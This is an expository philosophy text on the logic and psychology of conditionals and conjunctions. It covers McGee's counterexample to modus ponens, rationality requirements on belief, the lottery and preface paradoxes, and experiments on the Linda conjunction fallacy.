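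Lewis kept the material conditional as his account of the truth conditions of "if A, B". In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986), he treated Adams's thesis as a claim about when people can properly assert conditionals, and he still had to explain it. He adopted Frank Jackson's explanation that a speaker who asserts "if A, B" believes the material conditional and would still find it probable supposing A.

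Lewis (1986) reports Jackson's view that someone who thinks A is almost certainly false might assert a conditional with A as its antecedent, instead of just denying A, because the hearer may know something that the speaker doesn't. For example, Ben thinks the bridge is almost certainly open. If he tells Ann only that, and she then learns that it is closed, he has told her nothing useful, but she could still use the information that the ferry is running if the bridge is closed.

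### What a "no" means

Jackson's explanation concerns asserting conditionals, but people also deny them. On the textbook account, as in Hall's Twin Earth case, someone who denies "if A, B" is committed to both A and "not B". Edgington uses an opinion poll to argue that our own "if" doesn't work this way.

Suppose a pre-election poll asks people to answer "Yes", "No" or "No opinion" to a list of claims. An honest and careful respondent says yes to "The Labour Party won't win" and no to "If Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". He doesn't seem to have contradicted himself. Yet on the textbook account of conditionals, his second answer commits him to thinking that Labour will win, which would make him as inconsistent as someone who said yes to "It's red and square" and no to "It's red".

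H. P. Grice defended the textbook account by distinguishing what is true from what is misleading to say. If you know that John is in the pub, telling someone "He is in the pub or the library" is true but misleading. This distinction works well for "or", because you should still say yes if a pollster asks whether you believe that sentence. It doesn't explain the answer about the health service, because the pollster only wants the respondent's opinions.

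Timothy Williamson has a better defence. He agrees that people use the Ramsey test, but thinks it is a quick, fallible heuristic for judging material conditionals. The test can go wrong when we rely on testimony. In one of his examples, a faulty detector at a nuclear plant controls several warning lights. When the detector works, all the lights are red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't. When it doesn't work, each light is red or green at random.

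Accepting two conditionals can commit someone to rejecting their shared antecedent, even if neither conditional does so by itself. For example, one engineer sees only a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees only a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. A controller who trusts them both can accept both reports as material conditionals and conclude that the detector isn't working. She can't accept both by the Ramsey test, because she can't suppose that the detector is working and be confident both that the core is overheating and that it isn't.

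The Ramsey test is hard to explain as a heuristic for judging the material conditional, because its errors would have to be very large. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of snow and a 0.2 chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. Read as a material conditional, "If it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance of snow falls to 0.25, that probability rises to 0.8. People would still give the conditional a probability of 0.2, so their error would grow from 0.4 to 0.6, and it is hard to see why a change in the forecast should make them worse at judging it.

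Another approach makes "if" stricter. Anthony Gillies, for example, holds that "if A, B" is true when B is true in every relevant possibility where A is true. On this account, saying "no" to a conditional can mean little more than "not necessarily". The table shows what Ann's "no" to Ben's sentence would mean.

| Account of "if" | What Ann's "no" amounts to | Is she committed to the bridge being closed? |
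|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | The bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running | Yes |
| Stalnaker | The ferry isn't running in the nearest world where the bridge is closed | No |
| Adams | Her credence that the ferry is running, supposing that the bridge is closed, is low | No |
| Strict conditional | In some relevant possibility, the bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running | No |

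Geach thought that rejecting a claim is the same as asserting its negation. That doesn't settle which row is right, because the accounts disagree about what the negation of a conditional is. Some followers of Adams read "It's not the case that if A, B" as "If A, not B". This works well for a hidden geometric figure. Without knowing whether it is a pentagon, you can safely deny that if it is a pentagon, it has six sides, because you are sure that if it is one, it doesn't. It works less well for a fair coin. Someone might say no to "If you toss it, it will land heads" because she isn't confident enough to say yes, but she wouldn't accept "If you toss it, it won't land heads" either.

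The form of the question also affects what an answer shows. A person can take "If the bridge is closed, is the ferry running?" as a question about the ferry that applies only if the bridge is closed. If she knows the bridge is open, she may answer "not applicable", as people without children do when a form asks how many children they have. A blank answer might therefore mean that she rejects the antecedent, rather than that she has no opinion about the conditional.

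### From the conditional and its antecedent to the consequent

Ben's yes doesn't commit him to either part, but it may commit him to the consequent once he also believes the antecedent. If he is certain that the bridge is closed, and certain that the ferry is running if the bridge is closed, he should be certain that the ferry is running. If his credence in the antecedent is 0.9, and his credence in the consequent given the antecedent is also 0.9, his credence in the consequent should be at least 0.81. So if belief required a credence of 0.85, he could believe both premises without believing the conclusion. The loss of confidence is small, and similar losses can occur in any argument with more than one uncertain premise.

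McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, describes a much larger loss. Polls before the 1980 US presidential election showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe the first two of these claims, but not the third:

1. If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
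2. A Republican will win.
3. If it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.

Suppose someone gives Reagan a 90% chance of winning the election, Carter 9.9% and Anderson 0.1%. Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans in the race, so she is certain that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. She is also 90.1% confident that a Republican will win. But she is only 1% confident that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will, because Anderson has just 0.1% of the 10% left for candidates other than Reagan.

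Another of McGee's examples has the same structure. Someone sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a distant net. He believes that if the creature is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He also believes that it is a fish, but he doesn't believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and a creature with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

The main reply is that these arguments aren't instances of modus ponens. By the Ramsey test, we assess the first election claim by supposing both that a Republican wins and that Reagan doesn't, which leaves only Anderson. We assess the third by supposing only that Reagan doesn't win. Our confidence in a Republican victory depended almost entirely on Reagan, so we lose it when we suppose that he doesn't win.

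Edgington can therefore read the first claim as "If a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will". The argument then has the form "If A and C, then B; A; so if C, then B", which is unreliable even in simple cases. You can be nearly certain that Sue is giving a lecture without thinking that if she was badly injured on the way to work, she is giving a lecture. Edgington can still accept modus ponens, because she applies it only when the consequent is a proposition, and on her view the consequent of McGee's first claim isn't one.

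This reply is less attractive to people who think that conditionals express propositions. Those who accept the material conditional can say that the third claim is true if Reagan or Anderson wins, so we should be 90.1% confident of it. Stalnaker can reject the first claim, because the nearest world where a Republican wins is almost certainly one where Reagan wins, and if we move from that world to the nearest one where Reagan doesn't win, Carter does. Both replies keep modus ponens, but each requires us to change our minds about a sentence that seemed easy to judge.

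McGee argues that the conflict goes deeper than a few odd examples. He considers the law of exportation, by which "If A and C, then B" implies "If A, then if C, B". The following sentence is plainly true:

If either A is false or B is true, and A is true, then B is true.

Exportation implies that if either A is false or B is true, then if A is true, B is true. If modus ponens applied to this conditional, anyone who accepted "Either A is false or B is true" would have to accept "If A, B", and "If A, B" would be equivalent to the material conditional. So a person who accepts exportation and rejects the material conditional has to restrict modus ponens.

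Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, instead argue that two features of the example's wording interfere with our intuitions about the inference. One is that "a Republican" can be specific or non-specific. People might take it to refer to Reagan in particular in the second claim, while the first claim is about whichever Republican wins. This explanation fits the election example well, but the ambiguity has no obvious counterpart in the lungfish example.

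McGee saw every reason to accept modus ponens for conditionals that don't contain other conditionals, such as Ben's. The difference between supposing something and being fairly confident of it matters more for nested conditionals. Someone who had seen the polls and later learned for certain that a Republican had won, but not which one, should accept that if it wasn't Reagan, it was Anderson.

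## Does rationality commit a believer to the parts, and the parts to the whole?

Ben can accept his conditional and reject both of its parts without being at fault, but Ann has less freedom with her conjunction. Suppose Distribution is false, and Ann believes "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" but doesn't yet believe that the bridge is closed. She still seems committed to the claim about the bridge, and we need to explain what that commitment is.

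### Commitment and performance

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, distinguishes what a person is committed to believing from how well she fulfills that commitment. In his example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. Jones says so when asked, and he includes Joe when he invites all of Bill's children to a party. When Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue, he becomes committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but he may not have worked this out. Once he does, his performance improves but his commitments stay the same.

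"Ann believes that the bridge is closed" could therefore mean that her beliefs commit her to that claim, that she has at least some of the dispositions of someone who believes it, or that she has shown those dispositions, for example by saying that the bridge is closed. If Ann fully believes her conjunction, the sentence is true in the first sense even if she has never thought about the bridge by itself. The dispute over Distribution is mostly about the second sense.

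People fail to live up to their commitments because of poor memory, limited powers of calculation or emotional upset. They still have the commitments, and Levi says they ought to take steps to do better. But he doubts that models of rational belief predict behavior well. If he is right, working out Ann's commitments gives us a standard for judging what she says about the bridge, but not a reliable forecast of it.

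In *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, Williams describes how commitments come up in an argument. Beth thinks the butler is innocent of murder. But she also believes that the murderer was in the shed at midnight, that the murderer was on the staff, that the person in the shed was over six feet tall, and that the butler is the only member of the staff that tall. Her friend Ada points out that these beliefs commit her to the butler's guilt. Beth can accept the conclusion or give up one of the four beliefs. She can also stubbornly do neither, but that would be less than perfectly rational.

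In another of Williams's examples, Beth doesn't accept the classical assumption that a number must be either rational or not rational, so she says that a proof relying on it doesn't commit her to its conclusion. Ada replies that people's commitments depend on which logic is correct, whether or not they accept it. Ann can't make the same objection as Beth, because the step from "A and B" to A is valid both in classical logic and in the intuitionistic logic that Beth prefers.

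### Giving up the whole instead

Suppose Ann drives to the river and sees cars crossing the bridge. Her conjunction still entails that the bridge is closed, but it would be absurd for her to conclude this. She should give up the conjunction, though she can keep believing that the ferry is running.

*Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) distinguishes logic from reasoning. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. A rule of logic specifies only that certain claims imply another. It doesn't require someone who believes the premises to believe the conclusion, because she may do better to drop a premise.

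Even when the conclusion is acceptable, there may be no point in adding it to one's beliefs. Minds are finite, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill one's memory with as many consequences of one's beliefs as possible. Anyone who believes that she is wearing blue socks could infer that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and could keep adding alternatives without end. Harman applies this objection only to explicit beliefs, because implicit ones don't clutter the mind.

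Clutter is less of a problem for a conjunction like Ann's, which has only two conjuncts. But a warehouse manager who accepts a 400-line inventory as one long conjunction has no reason to think about each line separately unless someone asks for one of the items.

### A requirement on the combination

Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, formulates a requirement for modus ponens that avoids both problems. Rationality requires of a person that, if she believes p and believes that if p then q, and if it matters to her whether q, then she believes q. We can write a requirement for conjunction in the same way:

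Rationality requires of N that (if N believes "A and B", and it matters to N whether A, then N believes A).

There is a matching requirement for B. The clause about what matters to N deals with clutter, and the brackets let her give up the conjunction instead of believing A. Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement, because "rationality requires" applies to the whole conditional inside the brackets. The narrow-scope version is different:

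If N believes "A and B", and it matters to N whether A, then rationality requires of N that she believe A.

Under both versions, Ann is no longer at fault if she gives up the conjunction. They differ in what they require of her while she still believes it. The narrow version requires her to believe that the bridge is closed, even if she got the conjunction from a silly rumor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a related objection by Broome to the principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Every claim implies itself, so the principle would mean that people ought to believe everything they already believe, however carelessly they formed those beliefs.

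Suppose Ann believes the conjunction and is planning a trip across the bridge, but doesn't believe that the bridge is closed. She is violating the wide-scope requirement, but this doesn't show that she really believes the bridge is closed, since she is at fault because she lacks that belief. To meet the requirement, she has to either give up the conjunction or come to believe that the bridge is closed, and the requirement doesn't determine which. If she read the conjunction on an official notice this morning, she probably should believe that the bridge is closed, but that is because of her evidence.

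Usually a critic doesn't know whether Ann believes the conjunct and wants to infer that she does from her belief in the conjunction. The requirement supports that inference only if we also assume that Ann meets it. That assumption is about Ann and doesn't follow from logic. It will usually be true, since the step from conjunction to conjunct is so easy, but it might be false if she is tired or distracted.

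If we accept Booleanism, the requirement needs another restriction. On that view, the solution to Elsa's Sudoku is a conjunct of the rules and clues she believes, and it matters to her what goes in the top right cell, so the requirement as written would make her irrational for not having solved the puzzle already. A Booleanist could limit the requirement to conjuncts that the believer can easily recognize as conjuncts.

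It is also unclear how serious it is to violate such a requirement. Broome finds no satisfactory argument that people have a reason to do what rationality requires of them, although he doesn't claim that they have no such reason. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that philosophers in this debate have failed to distinguish three types of normative assessment, one of which is giving a reasoner first-personal directives. We can judge that Ann's beliefs fall short of a standard without telling her what to do next or blaming her. For example, if she fell asleep just after reading the notice, her beliefs may fall short, but it would be odd to blame her.

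### What the probabilities allow

The compositional view also requires the step from the parts to the whole, at least if believing "A and B" consists in believing A and believing B. Anyone who had both beliefs would then believe the conjunction.

For credences that obey the laws of probability, the conjunction has to stay within these bounds:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

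The upper bound holds because A and B are both true whenever "A and B" is true. The lower bound holds because the conjunction is false only if A or B is false, and the probability of that is at most (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)). The probability of the conjunction is therefore at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose Gina has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is closed and 0.8 that the ferry is running. Her credence in the conjunction must be between 0.7 and 0.8. If she thinks the two claims are independent, so that learning that one is true wouldn't change her confidence in the other, it should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

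The Lockean thesis equates belief with a high enough credence. Under this thesis, a coherent person who believes a conjunction also believes each conjunct, wherever the threshold for belief is set, because her credence in each conjunct is at least as high as her credence in the conjunction.

Belief doesn't always pass from the parts to the whole. If the threshold for belief is 0.75 and Gina treats the claims as independent, she believes each conjunct but not the conjunction. The same problem can arise at any threshold t between 0 and 1, because two independent claims that each have a credence of t have a conjunction with a credence of t × t, which is less than t.

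Hugo has the same credences in the parts as Gina, but he is certain that the ferry runs only when the bridge is closed. His credence in the conjunction is therefore 0.8, the same as his credence that the ferry is running, and he believes it. So even exact credences in the parts don't determine whether a person believes the conjunction. That also depends on the person's credence in one part given the other, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Hugo's credence that the ferry is running, given that the bridge is closed, is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, while Gina's is 0.8.

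### The lottery and the preface

With more claims, the gap between the parts and the whole can become enormous. Take 100 claims, each with a probability of 0.99. How likely they are to be true together depends on how they are related:

- If they are all true or all false together, the probability of the conjunction is 0.99.
- If they are independent, it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37.
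- If exactly one of them must be false, it is 0.

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, someone who knows this believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Exactly one of these beliefs must be false. She also believes that one ticket will win. If she had to believe the conjunction of everything she believes, she would have to believe that every ticket will lose and that one will win.

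David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox is about someone who has written a careful work of nonfiction. She has good grounds for every claim in the book, but she says in the preface that it probably contains mistakes, because careful books usually do. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.99. Her credence that at least one is false should then be about 0.63. If believing a claim requires a credence of at least 0.95, she believes each claim, but she believes neither that all of them are true nor that at least one is false. If the book makes 299 such claims, her credence that at least one is false rises just above 0.95, so she believes that too, and her beliefs can't all be true.

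Smith points out in *Risky Belief* that the problem arises even without the author's belief about mistakes, as long as the conjunction of her claims is more likely to be false than true. It would then seem unreasonable for her to believe the conjunction, even though she reasonably believes each claim.

The lottery paradox is easier to explain away than the preface paradox. If a ticket holder still regards the result as open, she doesn't believe that her ticket will lose, so we can't use that belief to derive the contradiction. This explanation doesn't work nearly as well for the author, who sincerely asserts every claim in her book.

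On Levi's stricter notion of full belief, someone who fully believes a claim no longer treats its falsehood as a serious possibility. A lottery ticket holder treats winning as a serious possibility, so she doesn't fully believe that she will lose. Full belief requires a credence of 1, and if each of a finite number of claims has a credence of 1, so does their conjunction, so the risk of error doesn't build up. But an author who fully believes every claim in her book is committed to denying that it contains a mistake, so she can't consistently also fully believe her preface's admission that it does. In *Deductive closure*, Levi (2012) reviews his disagreement with Kyburg about whether full beliefs should be closed under deductive consequence.

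On Levi's view, a credence of 1 is necessary for full belief but not sufficient. Suppose a statistician is estimating a number that could be anywhere on an infinite line, and she thinks it is equally likely to be in any stretch of a given length. There are infinitely many such stretches, so she must give each one probability 0. For each stretch, then, her credence that the number isn't in it is 1. But the number must be in one of them, so if a credence of 1 were enough for full belief, she would face an infinite version of the lottery paradox.

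### Should people believe the conjunction of their beliefs?

Richard Foley and David Christensen think rationality doesn't require people to believe the conjunction of their beliefs. Foley accepts the Lockean thesis and concludes that a rational person can knowingly have inconsistent beliefs. Christensen thinks logic constrains rational people's degrees of confidence through the laws of probability, but doesn't require all their beliefs to fit together. Harman thinks a rational person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false.

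One objection is that we need to combine beliefs to reason. None of Beth's four beliefs alone implies that the butler did it. If she needn't combine them, it seems she could answer Ada by saying that she believes each one but not all four together.

Foley and Christensen can reply that Beth's degrees of confidence still limit what she can say. If she gives each of the four claims a credence of 0.95, her doubts add up to at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so her credence that the butler did it should be at least 0.8. She then can't reasonably keep insisting that he is innocent. If the argument had 40 premises, her doubts could add up to more than 1, and nothing would follow about how confident she should be in its conclusion. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* uses probabilistic confidence levels to explain how people can usually reason with conjunctions, even if they needn't believe every conjunction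 of their beliefs.

Combining beliefs without limit also causes trouble for the idea of commitment. Williams imagines that Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but, because of bad testimony, also believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms imply the theorem, so her beliefs are inconsistent. In classical logic, inconsistent claims imply everything, so she seems committed to believing that the moon is made of green cheese. Most of us have some hidden inconsistency in our beliefs, so this notion of commitment is useless because it would commit most of us to everything.

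Wide-scope requirements make this less absurd. Ada's beliefs can't all be true, and she can fix this by giving up her belief about the theorem, without considering the moon. But we still need a way to say that she is committed to ordinary theorems of arithmetic and not to the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

On the other side, Evnine (1999) argues in *Believing Conjunctions* that it is rational for a person to believe the conjunction of her beliefs, and he responds to both paradoxes. Mark Kaplan also defends this principle. According to Smith, Kaplan suggests that someone can rationally believe a claim with a credence below 0.5. He can therefore accept the arithmetic of the preface paradox and still allow the author to believe everything in her book.

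Smith argues that it is sometimes impossible to believe each part without believing the whole. He imagines inviting ten people to a party. All ten say they will come, and on his evidence each is 90% likely to come. If they are independent, the chance that all ten will come is only about 35%. Smith doubts that anyone could follow the obvious advice, which is to believe of each guest that he or she will come but not to believe that all ten will.

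He compares the party to checking his front door and then his back door. He believes both are locked, but he doesn't remember putting the two beliefs together and doubts he needed to. Similarly, if he told us one by one that each of the ten guests was coming, we would say he believed they were all coming. He would also have to avoid believing many smaller conjunctions. The chance that seven particular guests will all come is about 48%, and there are 176 groups of seven or more.

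If believing each of the ten claims already amounts to believing their conjunction, Smith can't give up the conjunction without giving up at least one of the ten. But he has good reason to believe each of them, and it would be unfair to stop trusting a reliable guest just to avoid believing a conjunction. He concludes that he is justified in believing that all ten will come, even though that is unlikely.

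Smith doesn't think that beliefs always combine in this way. Lewis, for example, never believed the impossible conjunction of his beliefs about Princeton. Smith reports that Evnine limits the principle to beliefs in a single compartment of the mind, which would exclude Lewis's case. The book's author can probably avoid believing the conjunction too, since it takes a further inference to get from her individual claims to "Every claim in this book is true", but Smith thinks she doesn't need to avoid it.

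Smith uses the example of a judge to make justified belief in something improbable seem less strange. The judge has convicted 100 people, each 98% likely to be guilty given the evidence. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 100 are guilty is only about 13%. But we wouldn't say she acted unjustly, and we can't ask her to convict each defendant without convicting them all.

The comparison supports keeping each individual verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge should believe they were all correct. If someone asks her whether all 100 defendants were guilty, she can say "Probably not" without reopening any case. Similarly, a host who sets ten places might pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Peter comes, and the same for a ticket on each of the other guests. She might still refuse to pay even 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar only if all ten come. She isn't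 confused, and her choices suggest that expecting each guest is different from expecting all of them.

Smith can answer that bets measure credence, which is distinct from belief. The disagreement then depends on whether the Lockean thesis is true. If it is, the host believes that each guest is coming without believing that all ten are, provided the threshold is above 0.35 and no higher than 0.9. If belief is separate from credence, she may well believe that all ten are coming, and we would need to know how she put her beliefs together. The choice between these views matters less with only two guests, because if she is 95% confident in each, she should be at least 90% confident that both will come.

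## Do people who endorse a conjunction endorse its parts?

A coherent person is never more confident in a conjunction than in either conjunct, but real people often answer as if they were more confident in the conjunction than in one of its parts. The most famous evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations.

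Participants ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. Five were fillers, such as that she teaches in an elementary school. The other three were:

- Linda is active in the feminist movement.
- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Most people ranked the conjunction as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This mistake is the conjunction fallacy, which Pruss uses to argue against Distribution. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even people with no training in statistics to notice that one statement repeated the other with something added. When people didn't, they tried to make the relation more obvious.

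| Task | Participants | Share who put the conjunction above "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 students with no statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students who had taken statistics | 90% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
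| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Experts made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. Such a clot typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five problems like this, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom.

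Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people judging probability by representativeness, or how well an outcome matches their model of the person or process that produces it. An extra detail can improve the match but can't make the outcome more probable. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% put feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. When Tversky and Kahneman said only that Linda was 31, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below both conjuncts.

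A link between the conjuncts can have a similar effect. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age.

Ranking a conjunction as more likely than one of its conjuncts is different from accepting the conjunction. Someone can think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller without believing she is either. Their answers also may not reflect how likely they think each claim is.

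### Did the participants misread the question?

When "bank teller" appears in a list beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a reader might take it to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, ranking the conjunction as more likely is not a mistake, because Linda's description makes her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one. The "whether or not" version in the table was meant to rule out this reading. The fallacy was less common with that wording, so the misreading may explain some of the original answers, but 57% still made the mistake. The physicians seem not to have misread the question this way. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 said no.

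A neater control is to add "A and not B" to the list, which gives people little reason to read "A" as "A and not B". *The conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, 2004) used this control. According to the review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020), it made the fallacy less common than in the original experiments, but still prevalent.

Another possibility is that participants don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to do the Linda task and then explain the German word for "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Most were words like "possibility" or "conceivability". Of the 15 students who had committed the fallacy, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

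Hertwig and Gigerenzer think this is a sensible way to interpret the question, because people expect what they are told to be relevant, and Linda's description would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability. The description is irrelevant to comparing the conjunction with "bank teller", which anyone could do without reading it. But it is relevant to the mathematical probability of most of the other statements, so participants who ranked the whole list didn't need another meaning of "probability" to make the description relevant.

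Hertwig and Gigerenzer's account correctly predicts that fewer participants will commit the fallacy if they first say how typical Linda is of each group. Having already used the description to answer that question, they have less reason to take "probable" to mean "typical". Adding the question reduced the share of participants who committed the fallacy from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, the share fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer couldn't explain why this drop was larger.

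### Asking "how many?"

The most effective change is to ask about numbers of people. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 students estimated more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. In a second group, 3 of 23 did.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect. In their health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made this mistake when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group. Tversky and Kahneman thought picturing individual people makes it easier to see that one group is contained in the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" can't mean "how plausible".

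To decide between these explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer told some students that Linda had been picked by chance from the 200 women, and asked for probabilities. These students had a definite group to picture, but 67% committed the fallacy. Only 16% did so among other students, who were asked "How many of these women are bank tellers?" without being told how many women there were. So the wording matters a great deal. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that asking for estimates instead of rankings accounts for a little under half of the effect of frequency questions, but it doesn't explain this gap, since both groups gave estimates.

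Ambiguity in the word "probable" can't fully explain the mistakes. People made far more of them when asked "What percentage of the men?" than when asked "How many of the 100 men?", though the first question is hardly more ambiguous.

People can also make this error on "how many" questions when they see only one of the two questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) points out that in the health survey, by contrast, the same people answered both questions. Counting people may therefore help mainly by making the relation between the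 two questions easier to notice.

### Bets and the meaning of "and"

Experimenters can avoid the word "probable" by offering bets. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to bet on one of these sequences appearing in 20 rolls:

1. red, green, red, red, red
2. green, red, green, red, red, red
3. green, red, red, red, red, red

The second sequence is the first with a green added at the beginning, so it can't appear unless the first does. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the second, which has a more typical share of greens.

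Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought only the numbers of reds and greens mattered, not their order. On that reading, the popular bet was the right one, because the probability of two greens and four reds in six rolls is about 0.082, compared with about 0.041 for one green and four reds in five rolls.

Later experiments used bets on clearer statements. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability. This makes it hard to attribute most of the mistakes to the word "probable".

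The word "and" is also ambiguous. If Tom invites friends and colleagues to a party, he doesn't invite only the people who are both. Someone who read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group would be right to think they outnumber bank tellers. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson therefore told people that they would win a bet on a conjunction only if both events happened. They also discouraged people from reading "A" as "A and not B", but people still often violated the conjunction rule.

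Hertwig, Benz and Krauss argued in 2008 that the conjunction fallacy reflects reasonable interpretations of "and". *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) reports two new experiments that used the same procedure to check how people interpreted the word, and the results contradicted that claim. Misreadings probably inflated the original figures, but with careful wording and a suitable story, more than half of people's judgements can still violate the conjunction rule.

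### Evidence, or noise?

Assuming the mistake is real, Tentori and Crupi propose that people who make it are influenced by confirmation, which is how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Evidence e confirms a claim h when learning e makes h more probable, that is, when P(h|e) is greater than P(h).

Suppose that before reading the description of Linda, a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that she is a bank teller and a 0.1% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. After reading it, the reader changes these to 0.5% and 0.3%. The description has halved the probability that Linda is a bank teller and tripled the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, but the first is still more probable. If the reader chooses the statement that the description supports better, they will choose the conjunction.

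Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo tested this idea in 2013, in experiments that *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes. They told participants that a man called O. had a degree in violin performance and asked which of three claims was most probable:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

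Most participants thought O., who had a violin degree, was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, because nearly everyone owns an umbrella. But they thought his degree was better evidence that he gave lessons than that he owned an umbrella. Of those who committed the conjunction fallacy, 83% chose the conjunction that included music lessons. This suggests that the fallacy depends more on how strongly the evidence supports the added conjunct than on how probable that conjunct is.

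On this account, someone who ranks "feminist bank teller" highly may have used a judgement about evidence in place of one about probability. Her ranking then doesn't mean that she is confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller, or that she lacks confidence that Linda is a bank teller. But as with Felix's tickets, this account is harder to defend if she also bets on the conjunction.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain the fallacy by random error. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but sometimes misclassify one. If the true proportion is p and the chance of misclassifying any case is d, the average estimate is:

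(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p)

Suppose that among the cases someone remembers, 10% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 8% are feminist bank tellers. If the error rate d is 0.1, her average estimates will be 0.18 and 0.164. These are in the right order, but so close that random error will often reverse them. The reversals would usually affect fewer than half of her judgements, which is too few to explain the Linda results. Costello and Watts therefore allow more error for conjunctions, since there is more to check. If d rises to 0.15 for the conjunction, her average estimate for feminist bank tellers becomes 0.206, which is higher than the 0.18 for bank tellers.

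This account also predicts when people will do well. By the laws of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If d is the same for all four estimates, the errors cancel, so combining people's estimates in the same way should still give zero on average. Costello and Watts found that the result was close to zero, even though the same people made mistakes about conjunctions.

If they are right, a person who commits the fallacy may have coherent information about the whole and its part, and only her estimates are wrong. Tversky and Kahneman were suspicious of this kind of explanation and didn't share the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out".

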